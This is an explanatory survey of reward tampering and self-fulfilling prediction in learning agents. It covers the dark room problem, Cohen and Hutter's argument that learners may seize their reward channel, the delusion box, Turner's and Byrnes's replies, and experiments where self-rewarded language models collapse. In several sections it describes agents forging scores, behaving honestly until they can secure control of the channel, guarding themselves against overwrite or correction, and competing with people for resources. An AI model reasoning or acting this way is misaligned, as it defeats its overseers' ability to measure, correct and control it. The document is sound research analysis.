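Active inference deliberately encodes preferred outcomes as predictions, so an animal "expects" to be full. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Beren Millidge and colleagues, in which the agent supposes that its goals were achieved and asks "what would have been the most probable actions that I took?" Taken literally, this is the inference a Decision Transformer makes, and it would lead an agent to buy lottery tickets.

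Common versions of the theory avoid this mistake by scoring each plan on its *expected free energy*. If the agent can observe outcomes exactly, this reduces to the divergence between the outcomes it predicts under a plan and the outcomes it prefers:

$$G(\text{plan}) = D_{KL}\big(Q(o \mid \text{plan})\,\|\,P(o)\big)$$

Suppose the agent's preferences $P$ assign probability 0.9 to receiving 10, 0.09 to receiving 2 and 0.01 to receiving nothing. The ticket scores 3.83 and the sure payment 2.41. A lower score is better, so the agent takes the payment. Other preferences could reverse the ranking, but the agent would still know that the ticket wins only one time in ten.

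*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) uses a glass of water to illustrate another difficulty with using one kind of state for both beliefs and desires. In active inference, wanting to drink means predicting that one is drinking, and drinking makes the prediction true. But a thirsty agent could remove the mismatch between prediction and sensation just as well by predicting that it won't drink. A machine that controls its own inputs could instead fake the sensation of drinking, as in the delusion box.

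Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that evolution, habit or other people can give some predictions a high *precision*, or weight. Suppose an animal expects its fullness to be 1, its senses indicate 0.2, and it averages the two. If the expectation has four times the weight of the senses, the average is 0.84. The expectation hardly changes, so the animal has to eat to bring its senses into line with it. But the animal also overestimates how full it is. An agent built this way needs strong expectations about what it will do and weak ones about what it has already done, or it will imagine that it has eaten when it hasn't.

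### The dark room

If agents want only to reduce prediction error, they should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Hunger wouldn't drive them out, since it gets worse in a predictable way. Sun and Firestone say the theory has to explain why reducing error would make anyone leave, not just why people do leave.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an agent's inputs are from how surprising they are under its own model. If a person's model gives a probability of 0.001 to a day in a dark room and 0.1 to a day at work, the surprise, $-\ln p$, is 6.9 for the room and 2.3 for work. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in the dark.

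This explains why the agent leaves the dark room, but Sun and Firestone worry that the same reasoning could explain anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, one could also say that they dance because they predict that they won't stand still. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, Noam Chomsky similarly objected that such an explanation would fit any behaviour.

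Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer that agents reduce error over the long run, so exploring now can help them predict better later. Van de Cruys and colleagues say instead that agents optimistically predict full stomachs and good health, and act to make those predictions true. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that Seth and colleagues don't specify how long the long run is, and that a dying patient may still take an exciting trip that will never improve their predictions. They also argue that "optimistic" just means predicting what one wants, which brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* defends the idea that surprise depends on the agent's model, but it also rejects the appeal to optimism, because an agent that expects to sit in the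 dark would be just as "optimistic" when it did so.

The most useful objection for machine learning is that people who predict a bad outcome may act to prevent it. People who predict that they will drink too much on a night out may bring less cash or ask friends to watch them. If they acted to make their predictions come true, they would drink more. The language models in the running-total experiment behaved more like the theory's agents than like these people, because a history of errors led them to make more errors.

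The replies show that an agent can reduce prediction error and still stay active if it has suitable expectations. But the aim of reducing error doesn't supply those expectations, so a designer who wants the assistant to open documents has to build in that preference separately. If the designer instead builds in an expectation of high scores, writing the stock sentence will satisfy it.

### Will language models start to act on their predictions?

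*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are already close to being active inference agents. They have a model of their inputs, and their outputs affect the world when people publish them, act on them or feed them into other software. The main thing they lack is a quick way to observe these effects. Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to add one for commercial reasons, and describe three ways it could happen. A new model might train on text that an older one had put on the web, or developers might retrain a model on its conversations with users. The quickest feedback would come from a model learning continuously from its outputs and users' replies.

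They predict that as the loop gets tighter, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them act like agents. For example, the company might publish the assistant's answers on its help pages and train the next version on those pages. The stock sentence would then be easier to predict, partly because the assistant had written it so often.

This example needs only feedback, so it is much easier to believe than the prediction that models will acquire a *drive* to make the world predictable. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction task, learners seldom made later rounds easier until the researchers added population-based training. A tight feedback loop may therefore not be enough without a process that selects models for their later results. Kulveit and colleagues don't test this, and their argument comes mainly from the theory of active inference.

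They also point out that language models don't distinguish their own outputs from their inputs, and compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. They suggest labeling the model's text and the user's text differently. By the reasoning in *Shaking the foundations*, labels alone wouldn't be enough, because the model must also learn, through something like counterfactual teaching, not to treat text labeled as its own as evidence about facts it never saw.

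## Why would a capable learner trigger the reward signal directly?

The models that guessed at boxes and bought lottery tickets predicted rewards, most of which never came. A more capable learner would avoid that mistake by working out what its actions cause. But even with a flawless record of past rewards, it may not be able to tell what the reward depends on.

Suppose the company replaces the assistant's grader with a perfect one, which gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0. The grader writes each score to a log file, and the training program reads the file to find the assistant's reward. Two hypotheses fit the rewards so far. The *success hypothesis* is that the reward is 1 when the answer is correct. The *channel hypothesis* is that the reward is 1 when the log file contains a 1. As long as nobody tampers with the file, both predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule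 never changes the odds between them, however many answers are graded. Their predictions differ only when the score in the file doesn't match the answer, such as when a wrong answer has a 1 in the file, and that has never happened.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built an argument on this ambiguity in their 2022 paper *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the learner as its reward. Retelling the argument that year in The Conversation, in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter point out that past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera read. They made the box infallible so that nobody could blame the result on a badly chosen goal,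 but even a perfect measure of success has to reach the learner through some physical channel.

### The six premises

Cohen went through the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It has six premises:

1. The learner forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so seeks information that would improve its later choices.
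3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the success hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
5. Its range of actions is wide enough that some plan would give it lasting control of the channel.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

To defend the first premise, Cohen imagines a learner that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds to work out what scores points and the later rounds to score them. Cohen thinks many economically valuable jobs also require the worker to learn what counts as success while doing them.

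Whether a rational planner runs a test depends on the odds and on how much future it has left. Suppose the assistant averages 0.8 per answer by working honestly, and would get 1 every time by writing to the file if the channel hypothesis were true. It could find out by giving a wrong answer and writing a 1, at the risk of losing 0.8 once. If $p$ is the probability of the channel hypothesis and $N$ is the number of answers still to come, the test pays off on average when

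$$0.2\,N\,p > 0.8\,(1-p)$$

If $p$ is one half, more than four remaining answers are enough. If $p$ is 1%, it takes about 400, and if $p$ is one in a billion, about four billion.

A cleverer test would sacrifice almost no reward. The assistant could answer correctly and change the recorded score from 1 to 0.99. The training program reads the file, so the reward would be 0.99, which the success hypothesis did not predict. In the magic-box version, the learner slips a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Both results fit the channel hypothesis, which correctly describes how the reward arrives. Cohen has designed an agent that would not plan in this way, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

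Whether the third premise holds depends on the learner's surroundings. For a chess program, "winning brings reward" is far simpler than "a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a chess game, and its memory holds my score", so the program would have no reason to consider the second idea. But an assistant that manages files already has to model files, so the channel hypothesis adds very little complexity to its model of the world.

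Cohen's interviewers asked whether training could include cases where someone holds up a misleading piece of paper and tells the learner to ignore that reward. Cohen replied that the instruction would need its own signal, such as a button. The learner could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such exceptions might make the channel hypothesis too complicated to take seriously, and Cohen would like someone to study whether that works.

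### What the learner does with the answer

A learner that has confirmed the channel hypothesis may not start forging scores at once. If the assistant forges them openly and the company shuts it down after a week, it collects a reward of 1 a day, or 7 in total. Ten years of honest work at 0.8 a day would bring 2,920, and ten years of secure control over the file would bring 3,650. If it plans over ten years, it should work honestly until it can take control of the file and keep it. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as that of an assistant that cared about correct answers.

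Cohen and Hutter argue that the learner's efforts to keep control of its reward could put human survival at risk, because it could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. Raising its chance of permanent reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would still be an improvement, so it would compete with people for every available source of energy. Using other learners as guards might not help. Cohen suggests that the most capable learner could offer to secure the guards' rewards too, and they would have no reason to refuse.

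The first four premises, plus a file the learner can write to, are enough to conclude that it would forge its scores. The further conclusion that this would lead to catastrophe also requires the last two premises, which are much harder to check. Cohen presents the argument as conditional and names learners to which it would not apply. For example, a learner that optimizes only for the next hour's rewards has little time to make up any reward it loses by running a test, and it probably can't take over the world in an hour.

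### The delusion box

Cohen's learner has to discover that it can control its reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what different kinds of agents would do once they believed they could probably control their reward. It imagines a *delusion box* that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

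"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they try to maximise and how they weigh the future. Each can use a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its own input. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of that input, so it programs the box to replace the reward with a constant 1. It does this once the probability it gives to having a box exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using one. If that average is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The agent can leave the rest of its input unchanged, so it still sees the world accurately.

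The goal-seeking agent's goal is to observe something, such as a clean floor. It gets a single reward for reaching the goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. If cleaning takes ten steps and producing a convincing display of a clean floor takes three, faking it gives $2^7 = 128$ times as much reward. The agent will therefore try to use a box that produces such a display, even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it has one.

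The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. Each error an ideal predictor makes eliminates at least half the weight of the environments still under consideration. If the true environment starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent may make about 1,000 errors while learning it. But if all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent needs only about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box. It can then program the box to show an endless string of zeros, predict "zero" every time, and never make another error.

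Here the reward signal is predictive accuracy, and the designers presumably wanted the agent to learn about the world. The agent instead reproduces the reward by making its inputs trivial to predict. Kosoy's two-outcome machine also ended up with a perfect record on an easy sequence, but as a result of repeated updating. Ring and Orseau's agent plans this outcome, choosing actions for the number of correct predictions they will bring.

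More knowledge wouldn't stop the prediction-seeker from choosing easy inputs. Ring and Orseau also define a version that knows exactly how its environment works when it chooses its actions, but is still rewarded for an ordinary learner's predictions. This version can use its knowledge to pick the inputs that the learner can predict most easily.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, is designed to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step, so it looks for inputs it can't predict. A string of zeros from the box is consistent with every environment that contains a box, so while the agent watches it, the weight of the remaining environments can't fall below $2^{-20}$. Studying the real environment could bring that weight down towards $2^{-1000}$. The agent therefore won't keep using the box, and Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four that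 behaves as its designers intended. But an assistant built this way would open documents to learn something new, whether or not anyone needed an answer. The other three agents fail because their utility depends on inputs they can fake. Bill Hibbard later proposed changing this dependence.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The delusion box supplies a reward of 1 as long as the agent's original code is running, so the agent can lose reward only if that code is overwritten. It would guard itself for the same reason that Cohen's learner guards its camera. Survival is harder for the prediction-seeker, because it must replace its real inputs to make them predictable but needs those same inputs to spot danger.

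Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and they prove only some of them. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that it has a box, so the results don't show whether a real learner would ever discover it.

### A learner that decides it controls nothing

An ideal learner might draw a very different conclusion from ambiguous data. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, online by December 2011, Paul Christiano imagines a computer that runs something like AIXI inside an indestructible case. The computer receives inputs through one wire and sends outputs through another. The universe follows simple laws that the learner can infer.

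Christiano compares two models of this situation. In the first, called here the *control model*, the learner's choices set the voltage on the output wire and physics determines everything else. In the second, the *physics model*, the learner's choices play no special role, because physics governs the whole universe, including the computer. This model only has to specify where to read the inputs. Both models predict every input correctly, because the computer obeys physics and so always outputs what the physics model implies. But the control model needs extra information to locate the output wire and specify how the choices affect it. Christiano puts this at 10,000 bits, so AIXI's prior gives the physics model $2^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight.

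The physics model predicts the same future whatever the learner chooses, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect which one the learner picks. The choice depends only on the models in which actions matter. The control model is one of these, but it is far from the simplest. Christiano gives a deliberately silly alternative in which physics governs everything unless the learner outputs one particular 19-digit string, which brings a huge reward. If this rule takes 100 bits to state, the model has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of the control model. The learner would output the string, get no special reward, and move on to a similar model with a different string. Its behaviour would depend on which strange models happened to be short to state.

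An approximate version of AIXI might avoid concluding that its choices don't matter, because it can't simulate a universe that contains itself and so can't confirm that physics would produce each of its outputs. It can easily check that its choices keep appearing on the output wire, which favours the control model. Christiano thinks this protection is fragile, because the control model loses most of its advantage if the learner can observe even one of the physical events in its hardware that set the wire's voltage. By this argument, a learner that sees more of its own output channel is more likely to decide that its choices don't matter.

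One commenter argued that for every model in which a string brings a reward, there is an equally simple model in which it brings a penalty, so the two should cancel out. Christiano had considered this in the post and thought it very unlikely that all the strange models would cancel out. Another commenter suggested that a model that has already located the input wire needs much less information to find the output wire. Christiano agreed, but thought the remaining gap was large enough.

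A later commenter raised a more damaging objection. AIXI takes its actions as given and doesn't need to explain them, so the commenter thought the problem mainly affects learners whose actions something else can corrupt, or learners that must predict their actions along with their inputs, as joint AIXI does. Christiano's argument is informal, and nobody has shown the problem occurring in a trained system. But the argument does show that explanations other than success and the channel can fit a learner's record.

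### Reward as a shaper of habits

Cohen's learner and Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker both choose actions because they expect those actions to bring reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained networks usually won't work this way. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward or a desire for it.

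In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and throwing it away. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself. But its decisions come from its routines about rubbish, and none of them lead it to press buttons. It can also foresee that rewarding itself for pressing would turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves rubbish on the floor, which gives it a reason not to press if it cares about clean floors.

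Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around passing on theirs.

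Theorems that guarantee a learner will find the policy with the highest reward generally require it to try every action. Turner points out that a real system that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The assistant may never edit the log file by chance. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so during any given answer, the chance that it does so at least once in a million answers is about 0.1%. Training can't reinforce editing the file until the assistant has done it once and received the forged reward.

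Turner denies that a capable learner must try to find the source of its reward and maximise it. In the *Hear This Idea* interview, Cohen answers without relying on the word "reward". Cohen argues that a learner in an unfamiliar video game needs some observation from which it can judge whether it is succeeding. Any such observation reaches the learner through a physical channel, which the learner can interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. On evolution, Cohen replies that it is slow and learns only from what has happened, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy against imagined cases, such as the invention of sperm banks, before they arise.

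Cohen describes a system that "just wants to win at chess" as having an enormous bias towards the success hypothesis. The disagreement is then about the third premise, and much of it depends on the system's job. A robot with fixed habits can collect rubbish for years without working out what its reward depends on. Cohen's argument applies much better to a robot that has to learn a new job from feedback every week, because that robot does have to work this out.

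Turner's objection also has limits. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that real systems resemble AIXI. In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A planner that searches for actions with a high predicted reward can select forging a score without having done it before, as long as its model correctly predicts what forging would do.

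If Turner is right, learners are less likely to seize the reward channel on purpose, but they can still reproduce the reward by habit. The company could still end up with the stock sentence, because training can strengthen the habit of writing it even in an assistant that has no concept of a grader.

### Whichever explanation comes first

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes also disputes that a learner that plans is certain to pursue its reward. Byrnes considers one with a model of the world and a value function, and treats the value function as its desires. This learner can't look up the true reward for an imagined plan. It only sees the rewards that arrive, and a simple updating rule adjusts its desires whenever a reward differs from what it predicted.

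Under such a rule, the order in which the learner finds things out matters. Suppose the assistant values a situation by adding up weights for the features it notices. Each reward $r$ changes the weight of every feature present by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the predicted value and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. At first the assistant notices only whether its answer is correct, and that feature's weight rises until it reaches 1. Then the assistant learns about the log file. Every correct answer puts a 1 in the file, but the assistant already predicts a reward of 1, so the error is zero and the file's weight never leaves zero. Byrnes calls this effect "Finders Keepers", and psychologists know a similar one in animals as *blocking*. If the assistant had noticed both features from the start, each would have ended up with a weight of 0.5.

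A Bayesian learner, by contrast, gives each hypothesis a probability of one half after a million honest answers if the two started out equally likely, no matter which it thought of first. Cohen's second premise requires the learner to plan as if either hypothesis could still be true. Byrnes's learner plans by its existing desires, and if forging the file has a value of zero, it has no reason to test what forging would do. It may also see that the test would change its desires. One forged reward would produce a prediction error of 1, and with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the file's weight would rise from 0 to 0.1.

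Byrnes doesn't claim that this makes learners safe. In the case where the two features share the credit, forging without a correct answer is worth 0.5 and a correct answer is worth 1, so the assistant would forge only if the effort of honest work subtracted more than 0.5 from its value. Byrnes calls this a *weak wireheading drive*, in which the learner wants reward among other things, and thinks it more likely than a drive that overrides everything else. A desire for the signal itself is also less likely if credit goes mostly to events just before the surprise. But some learners may prefer explanations in terms of simple sensory signals, which would favour the channel hypothesis.

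A learner that protects its desires also has a drawback. Byrnes expects that by default it would try to sabotage the process that updates them, because the updates threaten what it currently wants. If training had accidentally taught the assistant to value confident answers instead of correct ones, it might leave the log file alone but still resist correction.

Cohen replies that a learner will do its job worse if it commits to one of two hypotheses that its data can't distinguish. In a game where the star has always been at the right edge of the screen, a learner may adopt going right as its goal. When the star moves to the left, a capable learner should try one explanation, see what reward it gets, and switch to the other if necessary. This works only if the learner still receives rewards, and Cohen accepts that some learners won't once people put them to use. Cohen expects these learners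 to be less useful for some tasks, which gives developers a reason to keep providing rewards.

### More tasks, more reason to think about reward

Neither side's argument shows how often ordinary training produces a learner that reasons about its reward. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this question with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the learner makes each attempt at a task either by thinking about what the grader will reward or by using a skill specific to the task. Training increases the frequency of whichever approach earns more reward, and each approach also improves with practice.

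On a single task, thinking about the grader can become the learner's main approach if it works better than other approaches from the start or improves faster. Training on more tasks tends to favor this habit, because practice on one task can carry over to the others. Suppose an assistant trains on 100 unrelated tasks, ten times each. A skill that works on only one task gets at most ten rounds of practice, while the habit of thinking about the grader could get 1,000. In the toy model's simulations, a habit that starts out rarer needs more varied training to take over, but it still takes over if the training is varied enough.

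The result depends on assumptions that favour it. The simulations assume that thinking about the grader helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The basic model also doesn't penalise the extra reasoning, and a commenter objected that a habit that only supplements the specific skills might not be worth learning. Language models have another advantage over the rubbish robot because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay did not analyse such models. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes one that moved in the direction the toy model predicts, increasingly following hints about its reward over direct instructions as training went on.

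## What do experiments with trained systems show?

The closest tests of self-fulfilling reward prediction use language models whose rewards depend on their own outputs. Since 2025, several groups have trained models this way on mathematics problems, where researchers can use an answer key to check whether the reward still matches correctness. The models usually improved quickly at first, but when training went on long enough, the reward often kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

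### Rewarding the most popular answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the questions it would later be tested on, without showing it the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so predicting the reward only requires predicting the model's most common answer.

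This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, a smaller model's solutions were, on average, more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training, so some of the votes must have changed from wrong to right during training.

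On AIME, only 37% of the labels were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the right answer to a question never appears, and the most popular wrong answer gets 17% of the votes. The other 83% of solutions are also wrong, so they correctly get a 0. But counting correct rewards makes the signal look better than it is, because every solution that gets a 1 is wrong, and training makes that answer more common. If its share grows to 90%, only 10% of the rewards will be right.

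Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same kind of reward in longer runs and tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on. On two of their three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. On this set, the model's accuracy roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed just as its reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with incoherent text and the number 1.

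A model that always answers 1 is a clear example of reproducing the reward. It always agrees with itself, so it gets the full reward, and anyone who forecast its score would always be right.

### Rewarding confidence

Other experiments reward a model for being sure of what it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called *self-certainty*. At each word, it compares the model's probabilities $\pi$ for the next word with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every word the same probability. It then averages the differences over the whole text $y$ written in reply to question $x$:

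$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With only two possible words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would score about 0.51. The formula does not measure whether the text is correct.

Even so, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 with this reward alone, compared with 63.6% when it trained on the true answers. On a test of reasoning about code, which neither version had trained for, the confidence-trained model scored 41.6% and the answer-trained one 34.1%. So a model's confidence contains some information about whether it is right.

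The gains may not last. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tried three confidence rewards on several models and found that accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes to below where it had started. One model that already had extensive mathematical training kept improving, while models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500 shows what the early gains consisted of:

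| Updates | Right answers in the required format | Right answers in any format | Answers in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The paper gives the total number of right answers after 40 updates as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers are probably swapped. Either way, the model gave no more right answers after 20 updates than it had at the start. It had only learned to put its answers where the scoring program checked for them. After 40 updates its official score was back where it began, but by the corrected total it had lost 30 right answers.

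Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to overconfidence. During training, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a second thought. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. However, in Qwen2.5-3B most of the drop came in the first 20 updates, when the number of right answers had hardly changed. The drop may be a symptom of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the errors.

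### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to the answers to a single question. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that give the most popular answer. Each update pushes this share towards

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its current behaviour. In other words, the full update would multiply the odds of the popular answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Real training covers only part of that distance each time.

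Suppose a round of training doubles the odds. The model initially gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time.

| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 0.84 |

The reward doubles while accuracy falls by almost three quarters. If the most popular answer had been correct, the same arithmetic would have improved the model. The reward can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the vote count.

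He and colleagues proved that if the same answer always has the largest share and each update raises that share, it converges to 100%. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in the answer it originally preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

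This process, known as *sharpening*, can't fully explain the collapse. If every problem kept its original leading answer, the model's accuracy would settle at that of its original majority vote, which is usually better than that of a single solution, but the model that answered 1 to everything did far worse. The leading answers must have changed, probably because one network answers all the problems. Suppose "1" leads on a few hard problems where the answers are scattered. Rewarding it there makes it slightly more likely on other problems, where it may start to win votes too. The experiments didn't track this process step by step, but they do show that training on one problem can change the answers to others. When He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where its highest-reward solutions were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

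Tuning didn't prevent the decline. He et al. tried five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and varied the main training settings. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole text, which shrinks with every word, so the model learned to write very short answers. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-word answer has a probability of less than 0.00003. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the text, and the model lowered that average by repeating itself, since repeated words are easy to predict.

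### Frozen labels and frozen graders

To test whether the feedback itself caused the collapse, Shafayat and colleagues removed it. They had the original model vote once on every question, then trained on those fixed labels. The labels contained all of the original model's mistakes, yet training stayed stable and the model did about as well as it had with labels that changed as it learned. Wrong labels alone therefore don't explain the collapse, which also requires the model to keep changing the labels during training.

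*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports more stable training after separating the reward from the current model. It attributes training collapse to a "self-consistent illusion", in which a model that judges itself from a single point of view converges to a trivial solution.

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result when they used a fixed copy of the original model to score how confident each answer looked. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. When the grader was updated along with the model, training stayed stable.

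The two results are compatible because a frozen label rewards only one answer to each question, whereas a frozen grader scores any text. The model can therefore drift towards text that the grader overrates. Letting the grader change prevented this particular exploit, but He and colleagues found that self-certainty also degraded in their runs, though more slowly than most of the other rewards.

Whether a model collapses also depends on how much training signal it gets. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon gave the same answer every time it tried a given question, with few exceptions. Its solutions to that question then all got the same reward, which left little to learn, so its accuracy stayed high. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented a collapse for three full passes, though longer training might still cause one. The model's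 reward quickly reached about 0.9, which may again have left too little signal to drive a collapse.

### Can exploration rescue the right answer?

Giving the model an incentive to vary its answers could keep popular answers from crowding out the rest. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong this incentive must be. In their simplest case, the reward is the probability that another solution agrees, and an extra term of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving all answers equal probability.

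With ten possible answers, the model collapses to one of them if $c$ is below 0.1 and spreads out over all ten if $c$ is above about 0.28. In between, the result depends on where the model starts. If one answer has 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, a $c$ of about 0.18 is enough to keep that answer from taking over. If it has 40%, $c$ must be about 0.27. Preventing collapse is therefore easier early in training.

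Hwang and Hwang also proved that this kind of exploration, which treats all answers alike, never changes the answers' order of popularity. It can keep the learner producing the right answer some of the time, but it can't make that answer more common than a wrong one that is already more popular. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 solutions was right, but it made a single solution less likely to be right. The added variety is therefore useful only if something else can pick out the right answer.

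Collecting more votes doesn't solve this either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish votes that go wrong because the sample was unlucky from votes that go wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time. The wrong answer may win in a small sample, but a larger sample will usually correct this. If the percentages are reversed, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win. There is generally no way to tell from the model's answers which case applies. Wang and colleagues therefore try only to reduce the harm from unlucky samples, by making training more cautious on questions where the vote is unreliable. Their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 settings.

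Correcting a wrong majority answer requires evidence from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and wins a larger share of the next vote. Its method uses an external tool to check answers before they become labels.

### Agents that made their world predictable

Experiments so far have rewarded models for consistency among their own outputs or for confidence in them. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language-model agents for predicting what would happen next. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and got 10 points for finishing a task. At each step they also predicted features of their next observation, such as their location and whether any objects would be visible. They got a small bonus when their prediction score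 rose from the previous step and a small penalty when it fell.

Over a whole attempt, these bonuses and penalties mostly cancel out and can add up to no more than 0.1 points, compared with a reward of 10. With the usual training method, every ALFWorld run still collapsed. A model with 4 billion parameters reached a success rate of 34.4% after 25 updates, but by update 85 it had stopped completing any tasks. By the end, it predicted its observations perfectly and used all 50 steps of each attempt without success.

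The collapse came from how GRPO, the training method, scales rewards. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average reward from each reward and then dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. When all the attempts fail, their rewards differ mainly in the tiny prediction bonuses. Scores of 0.02 and 0.04 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.002 and 0.004. Shrinking the bonus therefore hardly matters, and the agents collapsed at every bonus size Wang tried over a tenfold range.

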